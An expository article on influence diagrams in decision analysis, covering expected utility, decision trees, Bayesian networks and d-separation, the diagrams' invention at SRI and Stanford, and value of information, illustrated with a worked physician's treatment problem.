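# Influence diagrams in decision analysis and their causal extension

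## Decision problems, expected utility and decision trees

An influence diagram is a directed graph that represents a decision problem. It shows what is uncertain, what the decision maker can choose, what she knows when she chooses, and what she values. Decision analysts invented it in the 1970s. Decision analysis applies the mathematics of probability and preference to practical choices in business, government and medicine, and *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) traces the discipline to the 1960s. Analysts first used the diagrams to describe a problem and later to compute the best course of action. Other researchers went on to read the arrows as claims about cause and effect. All of this work builds on the rule of maximizing expected utility and on an older way of drawing a decision, the decision tree.

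### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* opens with the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. She has two possible acts, and there are two states of the world she does not control, rain and no rain. She can end up dry but encumbered, wet, or dry with her hands free. A utility is a number that measures how much she prefers an outcome. Suppose the utilities of these three outcomes are 5, 0 and 10, respectively, and the probability of rain is 0.6.

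The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

EU(A) = Σ Pr_A(o) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility.

The best act depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, as well as their order. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the recommended act would change. The zero point and the unit don't matter, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

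Henrion and colleagues stress that expected utility theory is normative, meaning that it concerns how a person ought to choose given her beliefs and preferences. Psychologists have documented many ways in which people depart from it, and philosophers dispute it as a norm. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. These objections also apply to influence diagrams in their standard form, which assume expected utility.

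Decision theorists also disagree about how to read Pr_A(o), the probability of an outcome supposing that the chooser does A. Evidential decision theorists read it as a conditional probability, where Pr(X | Y) = Pr(X and Y) / Pr(Y) is the share of the Y cases in which X also holds. Causal decision theorists add up the probabilities of the states in which doing A would produce the outcome. The two readings differ in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already filled a closed box, putting in $1 million only if she predicted that the chooser would turn down an open box holding $1,000. Turning down the open box is good evidence that the million is in the closed box but does not cause it to be there. The two readings agree in the umbrella example, because carrying an umbrella is no evidence about the weather.

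### The physician's problem

*Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* (Shenoy, 2009) compares methods on a medical problem small enough to solve by hand. A physician suspects that a patient has a disease D, which tends to cause a pathological state P, which in turn tends to cause a symptom S. The physician observes only whether the patient has S, then decides whether to treat.

The probability of D is 0.10. The probability of P is 0.80 for a patient with D and 0.15 for one without. The probability of S is 0.70 for a patient with P and 0.20 for one without. Her utilities depend on the treatment, on D and on P:

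| | D and P | P without D | D without P | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

All the probabilities run from cause to effect, but the physician sees an effect and has to reason back to the causes. Bayes' rule does this:

Pr(cause | effect) = Pr(effect | cause) × Pr(cause) / Pr(effect).

Here d, p and s mean that D, P and S are present. The overall probability of P is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.215, so Pr(d | p) = 0.08 / 0.215 = 0.372. Decision analysts treat the 0.10 as a degree of belief. It is the physician's prior probability, which she holds before seeing the evidence, and 0.372 is the posterior probability she should hold if she learns that P is present. Henrion and colleagues think the main attraction of this view is that it works where data are scarce, since an expert can supply a judgment where no frequency exists.

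Shenoy also assumes that D and S are conditionally independent given P, which means that for someone who already knows whether P is present, learning S does not change the probability of D. A physician who sees the symptom and does not know about P should raise her probability of D from 0.10 to 0.195. But if she knows that P is present, the probability of D is 0.372 with or without the symptom. In general, X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when Pr(x, y | z) = Pr(x | z) × Pr(y | z) for all their values, wherever Pr(z) is above zero.

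### Graphs that record independence

This kind of independence can be read from a directed acyclic graph, which consists of nodes and arrows arranged so that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y. The descendants of X are the nodes that can be reached from X by following the arrows.

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph together with a probability distribution that factorises along it. Each node holds the distribution of its variable given its parents, and the product of these is the distribution of everything at once:

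Pr(x1, …, xn) = Pr(x1 | parents of X1) × … × Pr(xn | parents of Xn).

The physician's three uncertain quantities form the network D → P → S, and the probability that all three are present is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.056. Five numbers specify the whole distribution, compared with seven for a table of all eight combinations. The saving is small here but grows quickly with the number of variables. For a chain of twenty two-valued variables, each with only its predecessor as parent, the network needs 39 numbers and the full table needs over a million.

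The graph also settles which variables have to be independent given which others. The test is d-separation (the "d" stands for "directional"), and it depends on how two arrows can meet at a middle node:

- In a chain, A → C → B, A and B are in general dependent, and observing C makes them independent. D → P → S is a chain.
- In a fork, A ← C → B, C is a common cause. A and B are again dependent until someone observes C.
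- In a collider, A → C ← B, C is a common effect. A and B are independent to begin with, and observing C, or any descendant of C, in general makes them dependent.

Suppose two fair coins are tossed independently and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. The bell is a collider, a common effect of the two coins. Given that the bell has rung, the probability that the first coin is heads is 2/3. For someone who then learns that the second coin is heads, the probability falls to 1/2, because the second coin already accounts for the bell. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on the causality blog of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's group, uses the usual name for this effect, "explaining away".

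A trail is any sequence of links between two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. A set L of observed nodes blocks a trail if the trail passes through a member of L at a chain or a fork, or if it passes through a collider that is outside L and has no descendant in L. L d-separates two groups of nodes if it blocks every trail between them. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) gives an example in which a common cause has two effects, which together cause a fourth variable, and the fourth causes a fifth. Observing the common cause d-separates its two effects. Observing the fifth variable as well connects them again, because it is a descendant of the fourth, which is a collider.

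Geiger and colleagues report a theorem that if L d-separates two groups of variables, the groups are conditionally independent given L in every distribution that factorises along the graph. If L does not d-separate them, they are dependent given L in at least one such distribution. Particular probabilities can still create an independence that the arrows do not show. For example, if P had been as common without D as with it, the two would have been independent despite the arrow from D to P.

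Geiger and colleagues also give an algorithm that tests for d-separation in time proportional to the number of arrows, and they use it to find which probabilities an analyst needs to get from an expert. Each node is given an extra parent that represents its probability table. If the observed variables d-separate that parent from the quantity of interest, the table cannot affect the answer and the analyst need not ask for it.

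### Solving the problem with a decision tree

A decision tree shows every way a decision problem can unfold, with events in the order the decision maker meets them. Each branching is either a choice she makes or a chance event, whose branches have probabilities. Every path from the root to a tip is one complete scenario, with a utility at its end. Shenoy traces the form to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that he began using trees routinely at Harvard Business School because many of his students were bright but had little mathematics. He used them so habitually that people called him "Mr. Decision Tree".

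The physician's tree starts with the symptom because she learns it first. Her choice comes next, followed by P and D, which she does not observe before choosing. These four two-way branchings make 16 paths.

The tree cannot use the probabilities in the statement of the problem. It starts with S, so it needs the overall probability of S, then the probability of P given S, then the probability of D given both. The analyst first multiplies out the eight joint probabilities, such as the 0.056 above. Adding the four that contain the symptom gives Pr(s) = 0.0560 + 0.0945 + 0.0040 + 0.1530 = 0.3075. Of that, 0.1505 also contains P, so Pr(p | s) = 0.1505 / 0.3075 = 0.4894. The rest follow in the same way:

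| Probability | Symptom shows | No symptom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Of this branch | 0.3075 | 0.6925 |
| Of P | 0.4894 | 0.0931 |
| Of D, if P is present | 0.3721 | 0.3721 |
| Of D, if P is absent | 0.0255 | 0.0255 |

The last two rows show the conditional independence again: the columns are identical.

The analyst then solves the tree backward from its tips. She replaces the branches at each chance node with their probability-weighted average, and at each choice she keeps the option with the highest value. Raiffa calls this "averaging out and folding back". The analyst first averages over D. If the physician treats, the value is 0.3721 × 10 + 0.6279 × 6 = 7.4884 when P is present and 4.1019 when P is absent. If the physician does not treat, the values are 1.2558 and 9.7707 respectively.

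When the symptom is present, averaging over P gives an expected utility of 0.4894 × 7.4884 + 0.5106 × 4.1019 = 5.7593 for treating and 5.6033 for not treating. When it is absent, the expected utilities are 4.4173 for treating and 8.9776 for not treating. Folding back keeps the larger value in each case, so the best policy is to treat if and only if the symptom is present. Averaging over S then gives the value of the whole problem, 0.3075 × 5.7593 + 0.6925 × 8.9776 = 7.988.

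Treating is better only when the probability of P exceeds about 0.476, and observing the symptom raises it only to 0.489. If 66% of patients with P showed the symptom, instead of 70%, the best policy would be never to treat. With 70%, never treating has an expected utility of 7.94, so observing the symptom before choosing adds only 0.048.

### What the tree costs

The Bayes' rule calculations were needed because of the form of the tree. Physicians know how often a disease produces a symptom much better than they know how often a symptom indicates a disease, so it makes sense to ask them for probabilities from cause to effect. But the tree has to follow the order in which facts become known, which is different. Shenoy calls the resulting preprocessing a major drawback because it mixes stating a problem, which is hard to automate, with solving it, which is easy. In this case the whole calculation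 takes 59 arithmetic operations, compared with 49 for the same problem as an influence diagram.

Raiffa's standard teaching tree had four moves: choose an experiment, see the sample, choose an act, and learn the truth. Statisticians who accepted only long-run frequencies as probabilities refused to assign probabilities to the two chance moves, seeing the sample and learning the truth, and Raiffa had little need for trees while he taught their methods. Someone willing to start from prior beliefs can calculate both sets of probabilities with Bayes' rule.

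A tree also requires the analyst to put everything in a single order, even where the problem leaves the order open. In the physician's problem, either P or D can come first and the answer is the same, but the amount of work differs. With D last, the four branchings for D below "symptom" are copies of the four below "no symptom", so the analyst can solve each once and use it twice. With P last, there are no such copies.

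The more serious drawback of decision trees is their size. A problem with n two-valued variables has 2^n paths, so fifty variables would give more than 10^15, and Shenoy regards a tree of that size as computationally infeasible. Much smaller problems can also need large trees. *Troubleshooting Under Uncertainty* (1994), a paper on planning repairs, estimates that a device with 5 components and 3 possible observations would need a tree with nearly 340,000 endpoints, because every order of observing and repairing is a separate path. Bielza and Shenoy (1999), in *Graphical Techniques for Asymmetric Decision Problems*, conclude that this growth limits trees to small problems.

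Trees have an advantage that is hard to match when later options depend on earlier events. If a failed test ends a project, for example, the analyst just leaves out the branches that would have followed. The physician's problem has no branches to leave out, and its tree is mostly repetition. Five probabilities and eight utilities specify the problem completely, but the full tree has 16 tips, with every utility written twice.

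## How influence diagrams were invented

The inventors of influence diagrams used decision trees in their work and had run into problems whose trees were too big to draw. Most of them worked at Stanford University or at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in nearby Menlo Park. Ronald Howard, an engineering professor who came to Stanford in 1965, gave decision analysis its name. James Matheson, who took his doctorate at Stanford, set up the first decision analysis practice at SRI in the mid-1960s, according to a biography by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. The group's early studies included a planned Mars probe and whether to seed hurricanes.

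In *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, a two-volume collection of the Stanford group's work, Howard and Matheson (1984) complain that many people mistake decision trees for decision analysis, which they compare to "confusing surgery with the scalpel". They write that most of the effort in a real analysis goes into finding and formulating the right problem and interpreting the results. Howard's teaching material shows that trees gave little help with formulation.

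### Two trees for one problem

In Howard's case *The Used Car Buyer*, a man named Joe finds a car for $100 less than the going rate. He then learns that 20% of cars of this model are "lemons", with serious defects in 6 of their 10 main systems. The rest are "peaches", with one defect each. For $13 a mechanic will test two of the systems before Joe decides whether to buy.

Joe can easily work out how often a lemon or a peach would fail the test. But his decision tree starts with the test result, so it needs the probability of a lemon given that result. Howard therefore draws a separate "Nature's tree", which goes from the type of car to the defects, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities for Joe's tree. The probability of a peach falls from 0.8 to 0.6 if the mechanic finds one defect and rises to 0.96 if he finds none.

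Analysts called this "flipping the tree", and the physician's problem also required it. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) describes the influence diagram as the single picture that replaced these awkward manipulations of two trees.

### The Persian Gulf study

*Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard, Matheson and colleagues, 2006) dates the first use of influence diagrams to 1973. The US Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to know how much its information was worth. The analysts modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf, where the information might have changed a decision, and found far too many scenarios for a conventional tree. The comment cites two SRI reports from this line of work: a 1972 pilot study by Grum, North and Williams, and *Decision Analysis of Intelligence Resource Allocation* (1974) by North, Miller and Braunstein.

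At first they wanted to make trees smaller, by merging branches that lead to the same future, and to ask experts for fewer probabilities. Howard and colleagues say they then found that the diagrams also made it easier for analysts, experts and policy makers to talk to one another, a benefit they had not planned for.

### The 1976 report on automated aids

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which was paying several universities and firms to work on decision aids, funded the next step. SRI already had a decision-tree program called CTREE, and Miller's *Software Development for Decision Analysis* describes a project whose smaller task was to move CTREE to other computers. The larger task was to develop a "morphology" of decision problems, a scheme for characterising them on which designers could base a set of computer aids.

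The analyst's conversation with the client was harder to automate. *An Interactive Computer Aiding System for Group Decision Making* (1978) argues that doing so is worthwhile because analysts usually know far less about a problem than their clients do, and the two sides spend a disproportionate amount of time educating each other. It proposes a program that would question decision makers directly and build a tree from their answers.

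SRI responded to DARPA with *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis* (1976), written by Allen Miller, Miley Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Thomas Rice under contract MDA 903-74-C-0240. The report described the influence diagram precisely enough for a program to compute with it. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter cites the report and Howard and Matheson's later paper as the first full description of how to factorise a joint probability distribution along a directed graph, as a Bayesian network does. The geneticist Sewall Wright, in 1921, and the statistician I. J. Good, in 1961, usually get the credit for the underlying idea.

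Work on automation continued at SRI. In *A Computer-Aided Decision Structuring Process*, Merkhofer and Leaf describe a multiyear project for the Office of Naval Research that produced a step-by-step, computer-assisted procedure for structuring decision problems.

### One description for people and computers

Howard and Matheson then wrote *Influence Diagrams*, the paper that made the diagrams widely known. It opens with the observation that nearly everyone has information that could help solve some problem, but most people have no training in mathematics. The paper, reprinted as Howard and Matheson (2005), presents the diagram as a description that a computer can process and a person without technical training can follow.

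Influence diagrams have three levels of detail. At the level of relation, the diagram shows only which variables depend on which. For example, income depends on age and education, and education depends on age. At the level of function, someone specifies the distribution of income for each age and education, and of education for each age. At the level of number, someone supplies the distribution of age, which depends on nothing else in the diagram, and all the other probabilities can then be calculated. Different people can work at different levels. An executive may know that sales depend on price and leave it to others to specify how.

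Mistakes about dependence become visible at the relation level. Shachter gives an example from oil leases. From 1956, the accepted model of competitive bidding contained an assumption, hidden in the mathematics, that a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing more about a lease's value from its competitors' bids. This is false, because winning suggests that the other bidders thought the lease was worth less. Oil companies overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases in the Gulf of Mexico before Capen, Clapp and Campbell published a corrected model in 1971. A graph of the old model connects the lease's value to the rival bids only through the company's own bid, which would look odd to anyone in the business.

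The paper still used trees to find the best decision, so the diagram had to be converted into one. In a decision tree, the decision maker knows everything that comes before her choice, but in an influence diagram she may not. In the physician's problem, the arrows run D → P → S and then from S to the treatment decision. The disease and the pathological state both come before her choice, but she observes neither. Converting the diagram from left to right would produce a tree in which she knows whether the patient has the disease before she decides whether to treat it.

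Howard and Matheson therefore let the analyst convert a diagram into a decision tree only if every node upstream of a decision has a direct arrow into that decision. They call such a diagram a decision tree network. If a diagram doesn't meet this condition, the analyst can often use Bayes' rule to reverse arrows until it does. In the physician's case, two reversals put the symptom first, which gives a tree like the one in the previous section. Joe could draw his problem in Nature's order and have a computer reverse the arrows.

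Their worked example has a test result, a decision, an uncertain outcome and a final value. They point out that the reversal is possible only because the outcome does not depend on the decision. If it did, the diagram would contain a loop, with the outcome affecting the test result, the result affecting the decision, and the decision affecting the outcome.

Analysts used this form of the influence diagram to state a problem, but they still solved it with a decision tree. Scott Olmsted's 1983 Stanford thesis and a 1986 paper by Ross Shachter showed how to compute the best policy directly on the diagram.

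### Dates and credit

Many accounts of the invention give loose dates. The firm ones are these:

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1973 | SRI analysts first use the diagrams, in the Persian Gulf study |
| 1976 | SRI reports to DARPA on automated aids |
| 1981 | Howard and Matheson copyright their paper, which circulates as a technical report |
| 1984 | Their *Readings* prints the paper in its second volume |
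| 2005 | The journal *Decision Analysis* reprints it, with a retrospective |

In *From the Guest Editor*, Horvitz (2005) introduced the reprint of Howard and Matheson's paper and explained that it had never appeared in the archival literature, so readers had to track down the technical report. He dates the diagrams to the late 1970s, but the SRI group's own account gives an earlier date. *Influence Diagrams*, a textbook appendix on the O'Reilly site, says the paper was published in 1980, but its copyright date is 1981. The retrospective lists the 1984 volume under 1983.

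Most writers credit Howard and Matheson with inventing influence diagrams, and the INFORMS biography says that the two worked together on creating them. *Simple influence diagram*, a help page from the software company Lumina, says that several people took part in the creation and that Howard and Matheson "refined and popularized" the result. The reports from the 1970s fit Lumina's account better, since North and Miller were writing up the intelligence work by 1974 and the 1976 report has five authors.

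The order of those five names varies. Howard and Matheson's paper and their 2005 retrospective cite the report with Howard first and Matheson second, while the 2006 comment and Shachter put Miller first and Merkhofer second. Howard and Matheson signed that comment along with Merkhofer, Miller and North, so it is the best evidence of what the group accepted. It also traces the diagrams to a particular project in 1973, whereas the retrospective dates them to the "mid-1970s". The fairest short account is that a team at SRI developed the diagrams on defence contracts, and Howard and Matheson wrote the paper from which most people learned about them.

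### Bayesian networks and artificial intelligence

While the paper circulated as a technical report, researchers in artificial intelligence were developing the same kind of graph without decisions or utilities. Pearl published a method for passing probabilities through a hierarchy of hypotheses in 1982, extended it with Jin Kim in 1983, and set out the general theory of Bayesian networks, also called belief networks, in a 1988 book. Shachter credits Pearl's 1983 work with Kim, his 1988 book, and a 1988 paper by the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter with bringing the factorisation to the attention of computer science and statistics.

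Pearl came to the subject partly from outside decision analysis. His references include Wright's 1921 paper on correlation and causation and a model of how people recognise letters in context. But he also knew the field. In 1976, the year of the SRI report, he and Antonio Leal showed that a computer could elicit a decision tree from a person by asking questions. He also cites C. W. Kelly and S. Barclay's 1973 paper on hierarchical Bayesian inference. Kelly's firm, Decisions and Designs, took part in the same DARPA program as Stanford.

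Pearl and the computer scientist Craig Boutilier disagree about how much artificial intelligence owes to influence diagrams. Pearl (2005) says in *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives* that they had only a mild influence on research in automated reasoning. In his view, graphical models are useful because they store probabilities in modules, can be built systematically, make independence explicit and allow efficient inference. He argues that the original influence diagrams lacked a formal basis for these features, and that Bayesian networks became the focus of research because they started from those features.

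Pearl's criticism is only partly fair to Howard and Matheson. Their paper defines exactly what a missing arrow means. Once a variable's direct predecessors are given, no other variable except its successors changes its probability. This definition makes the probabilities modular and some of the independences explicit. The rest of Pearl's criticism is stronger. Howard and Matheson had no general test for the other independences that follow from a graph, which d-separation later provided, and no efficient way to compute with the diagram itself.

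Boutilier (2005), in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the paper had a "substantial impact" on the field. Much of the conflict with Pearl's claim goes away because Pearl is writing about automated reasoning, where the task is to update beliefs, while Boutilier is writing about decision making under uncertainty. A Bayesian network does not represent choices or preferences, so researchers who wanted programs to act needed what the decision analysts had added. Boutilier cites work on decision theory in expert systems, planning problems with many variables, and influence diagrams with several decision makers.

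Decision analysts borrowed ideas in return. Shachter's chapter for decision analysts treats belief networks and influence diagrams as one family. It gives a fast algorithm for finding which probabilities and observations are needed to answer a question, the same problem that Geiger, Verma and Pearl had worked on using d-separation.

### Later names

The word "influence" was misleading because it suggests that one thing acts on another. Howard and Matheson had warned that the direction of arrows between uncertain quantities is somewhat arbitrary and need not match cause and effect. An analyst can reverse such an arrow with Bayes' rule, so it can hardly represent influence in the ordinary sense.

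Howard gradually changed his terms. In 1989 he introduced the "knowledge map", a diagram of uncertain quantities used to assemble what one person knows about a subject. His 1990 paper is titled *From Influence to Relevance to Knowledge*, and by 2004 he preferred "relevance". A "relevance diagram" contains only uncertain quantities, and Shachter lists the term as another name for a belief network.

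Howard and Matheson use "decision network" for an influence diagram whose decisions come in a definite order and in which the decision maker remembers at each decision what she knew and chose before. Writers on artificial intelligence often use the term for any influence diagram.

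## What the nodes and arrows of an influence diagram mean

An influence diagram consists of a graph and its accompanying tables. The graph has three kinds of node, and the meaning of an arrow depends on the kind of node it points to. The definition below is from *A New Method for Influence Diagram Evaluation* (Qi and Poole, 1993), with some names changed.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

A chance node, usually an oval, stands for an uncertain quantity. The arrows into it from its parents are called conditional arcs. As in a Bayesian network, the node has a table that gives a probability distribution for each combination of its parents' values. If the quantity is a fixed function of its parents, the function replaces the table and the node has a double outline.

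A decision node, usually drawn as a rectangle, stands for a choice. The arrows into it are information arcs. An arc from X means that the decision maker knows the value of X when she chooses. A decision node has a list of options but no probabilities.

A utility node, usually drawn as a diamond, stands for what the decision maker values. Its table gives a utility for each combination of its parents' values, and no arrows leave it. Older texts call it a value node.

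In the physician's problem, the arrows run D → P → S → T, where T is the decision whether to treat. D, P and T each also have an arrow into the utility node U.

| Node | Kind | Parents | Table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D, disease | chance | none | 0.10 |
| P, pathological state | chance | D | 0.80 with D, 0.15 without |
| S, symptom | chance | P | 0.70 with P, 0.20 without |
| T, treatment | decision | S | options: treat, do not treat |
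| U, utility | utility | D, P, T | the eight utilities |

Every number comes directly from the problem statement, so the diagram doesn't require the preliminary calculation that Shenoy considers a drawback of decision trees.

The arrow from S to T has no numbers attached. The physician's best choice depends on everything in the diagram, including quantities she never observes, so Shachter warns against the common habit of reading such an arrow as a list of what the decision depends on. For example, if nine patients in ten had the disease, she should treat them all, with or without the symptom, even though no arrow runs from D to T.

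### Strategies and expected utility

A policy is a rule for one decision that specifies which option to take in each state of the decision maker's information. A strategy is a set of policies, one for each decision in the diagram. The physician has one decision with two options, and her information has two possible states, so she has 2² = 4 policies.

Once someone fixes a strategy Δ, the diagram becomes a Bayesian network. Each decision node turns into a chance node that puts probability 1 on the option the policy picks and 0 on the others. The joint distribution is the product

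Pr_Δ(x, d) = Π Pr(x_i | parents of X_i) × Π δ_j(d_j | parents of D_j).

Here x and d stand for the values of all the chance and decision variables. The Pr terms are the chance tables, one for each chance node, and each δ_j is the policy for decision D_j, written as a distribution of zeros and ones. The expected utility of the strategy is

EU(Δ) = Σ Pr_Δ(x, d) × U(x, d), summed over all values of x and d,

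where U(x, d) depends only on the parents of the utility node. An optimal strategy is one whose expected utility no other strategy exceeds.

Suppose the physician treats only patients who have the symptom. The probability that a patient has D, P and S and gets treatment is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 1 = 0.056. The probability that a patient has all three and goes untreated is 0. Summing over all sixteen combinations gives the expected utility of this policy, and the other three work the same way:

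| Policy | Expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| Treat if and only if the symptom is present | 7.988 |
| Never treat | 7.940 |
| Always treat | 4.830 |
| Treat if and only if the symptom is absent | 4.782 |

The best policy and its value are the same as in the decision tree. Under that policy, 19.5% of treated patients have the disease, compared with 5.8% of untreated patients. The rates differ because the physician uses the symptom to decide whom to treat, not because treatment causes the disease.

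Listing every strategy works only for tiny problems. A choice between two options after ten yes-or-no observations has 2^1024 possible strategies, so practical methods have to avoid listing them all.

### The conditions of the classical form

Qi and Poole use Raiffa's oil wildcatter problem as their example. The wildcatter decides whether to pay for a seismic test, sees the report if he ordered one, and then decides whether to drill. He doesn't know whether the site is dry, wet or soaking, or exactly what drilling will cost. The diagram has two decisions, and in its classical form it must meet four conditions.

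The graph must have no cycles. The joint distribution multiplies the probability of each variable given its parents, which requires an order in which parents come before their children. A cycle through a decision would also mean that the decision maker knows in advance something that her choice will affect. Some real systems have feedback, as when prices affect quantities and quantities affect prices. Shachter handles this by giving each period its own price node and quantity node.

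A directed path must pass through all the decisions, which fixes the order in which the decision maker takes them. Howard and Matheson call this the "single decision maker" condition.

The no-forgetting condition requires that each decision and its parents also be parents of every later decision, which means the decision maker remembers earlier choices and the information behind them. When the wildcatter decides whether to drill, he knows the report and whether he paid for a test. To reduce clutter, Shachter leaves out information arcs that follow from this condition, so readers may have to fill in missing information arcs in a diagram with several decisions.

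No-forgetting is a natural assumption for one careful person, but it makes policies large. In a problem with ten rounds, each with one yes-or-no observation followed by one yes-or-no choice, the last choice has nineteen parents, and its policy needs an entry for each of their 524,288 possible combinations of values. Limited memory influence diagrams drop this assumption.

Finally, there must be a single measure of value. The textbook appendix *Influence Diagrams* lists this as one of three rules, along with no loops and no forgetting. The diagram may have one utility node, or several whose values are added together. A single utility table for the wildcatter needs 36 entries, one for each combination of test, drilling, oil and drilling cost. But the test costs 10, drilling costs 40, 50 or 70, and the oil brings in 0, 120 or 270, so three utility nodes, one for each of these parts, can hold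 the same information in 14 entries. The values must share a unit, so a decision maker who cares about both money and safety must put them on one scale before the diagram can represent her problem.

### What a missing arrow means

Leaving out a conditional arc is a stronger claim than drawing one. An analyst who omits the arc assumes an independence that holds whatever numbers go into the tables, while one who draws it only allows for a dependence, which the numbers may still cancel. Shachter gives the example of a contest that pays a prize if two fair coins match. The prize has an arrow from each coin, yet a player who sees only one coin still has an even chance of winning. Seeing both coins determines the result. An analyst who draws every possible arrow assumes no independence, because any joint distribution factorises along the resulting graph.

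The five nodes of the physician's diagram make ten pairs, and arrows join six of them. The other four pairs carry the diagram's assumptions:

- **D and S.** For patients whose pathological state is the same, the symptom is equally likely with or without the disease.
- **D and T.** The physician does not know whether the patient has the disease when she chooses. There is no arrow in the other direction either, so the probability of the disease is the same whether or not she treats.
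- **P and T.** She does not know the pathological state, and treating does not change its probability.
- **S and U.** Once D, P and the treatment are fixed, the symptom itself makes no difference to her utility.

The treatment needs no arrow to the disease it treats if D and P describe the patient's condition at the time of the choice. The benefit of treatment is then in the utilities, where a patient with both D and P scores 10 if treated and 0 if not. To model recovery, an analyst would add a chance node for the patient's later condition, with an arrow from T.

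Howard and Matheson read Joe's used car problem in the same way. Their diagram has no arrow from the choice of test to the condition of the car, on the belief that the seller won't swap the car after hearing which test the buyer wants. They draw an arrow from the test results to the buyer's final value only because a test might damage the car.

### Conditional arcs need not follow causes

The arrow from D to P runs from cause to effect. The diagram would be just as valid with the arrow the other way round and the numbers recalculated:

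| | With D → P | With P → D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Node without parents | Pr(D) = 0.10 | Pr(P) = 0.215 |
| Other node, parent present | Pr(P) = 0.80 | Pr(D) = 0.3721 |
| Other node, parent absent | Pr(P) = 0.15 | Pr(D) = 0.0255 |

The probability of having both D and P is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 in one diagram and 0.215 × 0.3721 = 0.08 in the other, and the remaining combinations agree too. The table for S is unchanged. The chain D → P → S has become a fork, D ← P → S, but D and S are still independent given P. Since the joint distribution is the same, every policy has the same expected utility in both diagrams. The physician should still treat if and only if she sees the symptom, and the maximum expected utility is still 7.988.

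A conditional arc shows how someone chose to write down a joint distribution. In a talk that Howard and Matheson reprinted, Daniel Owen, an analyst at SRI, defined an influence between two uncertain quantities as probabilistic dependence, which always holds in both directions. If a diagram has an arrow from a pathological state P to a disease D, someone who reads the arrow as causal would wrongly conclude that the pathological state causes the disease, even though the diagram's probabilities are correct.

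Shachter makes the same point with a fuel tank, its gauge, and a mission that needs a full tank. One network has arrows from the tank to the gauge and from the tank to the mission. Another has an arrow from the gauge to the tank and one from the tank to the mission. Both represent the same independences, so either can be used to calculate the chance of success from a gauge reading. But if the arrows are read as causes, the second network wrongly implies that moving the gauge's needle would fill the tank.

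The direction of the arrows still affects how many probabilities the analyst must assess. If she added the variables in the order S, D, P, she would need an arrow between every pair and seven probabilities instead of five. D and S would still be independent given P in the numbers, but the graph would not show it.

An arrow from a decision to a chance node means that the probabilities of the uncertain quantity depend on the option chosen. Shachter calls this a causal notion because the decision maker believes that her choice will affect the world. Bayes' rule cannot reverse such an arrow, since the decision has no probability distribution until someone fixes a strategy. So a diagram with these arrows contains some causal claims about the effects of the decision maker's options, even if its arrows between chance nodes have no causal meaning.

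### The value of an added arrow

To find out what an observation is worth, the analyst adds an information arc and solves the diagram again. The value of information is the rise in the best expected utility. The physician's problem gives these results:

| What the physician observes before choosing | Best policy | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | never treat | 7.940 |
| The symptom | treat if it is present | 7.988 |
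| The pathological state | treat if it is present | 9.280 |

Observing the symptom adds 0.048, as in the decision tree, and then learning the pathological state adds 1.292 more. If she knows P, the symptom adds nothing, because it carries no further information about D and her utility does not depend on it. The value is then 9.28 with or without the arrow from S to T.

A free observation can never lower the best expected utility, because the decision maker can always ignore it. It raises that utility only if some result would change her choice. Shachter (2016) calls this "materiality" in *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*. If only 66% of patients with P showed the symptom, the symptom would still be evidence of disease, but observing it would be worth nothing to the physician because it would not change her choice.

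Howard introduced the standard way to value information in *Information Value Theory* (1966). In his example, a company bidding for a contract imagines a clairvoyant who could reveal its rivals' lowest bid with certainty. If that bid were above the company's own cost, the company would bid just below it, and otherwise it would let the contract go. The company has to hire the clairvoyant before hearing the answer, so it averages its profit over everything the clairvoyant might reveal and compares the result with the best profit it can expect without the clairvoyant. If the company maximises expected profit, the difference is the most it should pay. No survey or test can reveal more about the rivals' bid than the clairvoyant, so the company should never pay more than this for one.

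Howard and Matheson showed that clairvoyance on a variable is one more arrow in an influence diagram. In their example, someone has to ban, restrict or permit a chemical that may cause cancer, without knowing how carcinogenic it is or how much of it people are exposed to. The best choice is to restrict it, at an expected cost of $2.2 million. With an arrow from carcinogenic activity to the decision, the expected cost falls to $1.1 million, so clairvoyance on activity is worth $1.1 million. They did the same for exposure, for both together, and for imperfect tests of each, in millions of dollars:

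| Information about | Clairvoyance | Imperfect test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carcinogenic activity | 1.10 | 0.24 |
| Human exposure | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 1.38 | 0.46 |

Values of information are not additive. Clairvoyance on both quantities is worth less than the sum of the separate values, while the two imperfect tests together are worth more than the sum of theirs. The exposure test has no value on its own, because the best choice is to restrict the chemical whatever the result, but it adds 0.22 for someone who also has the activity test.

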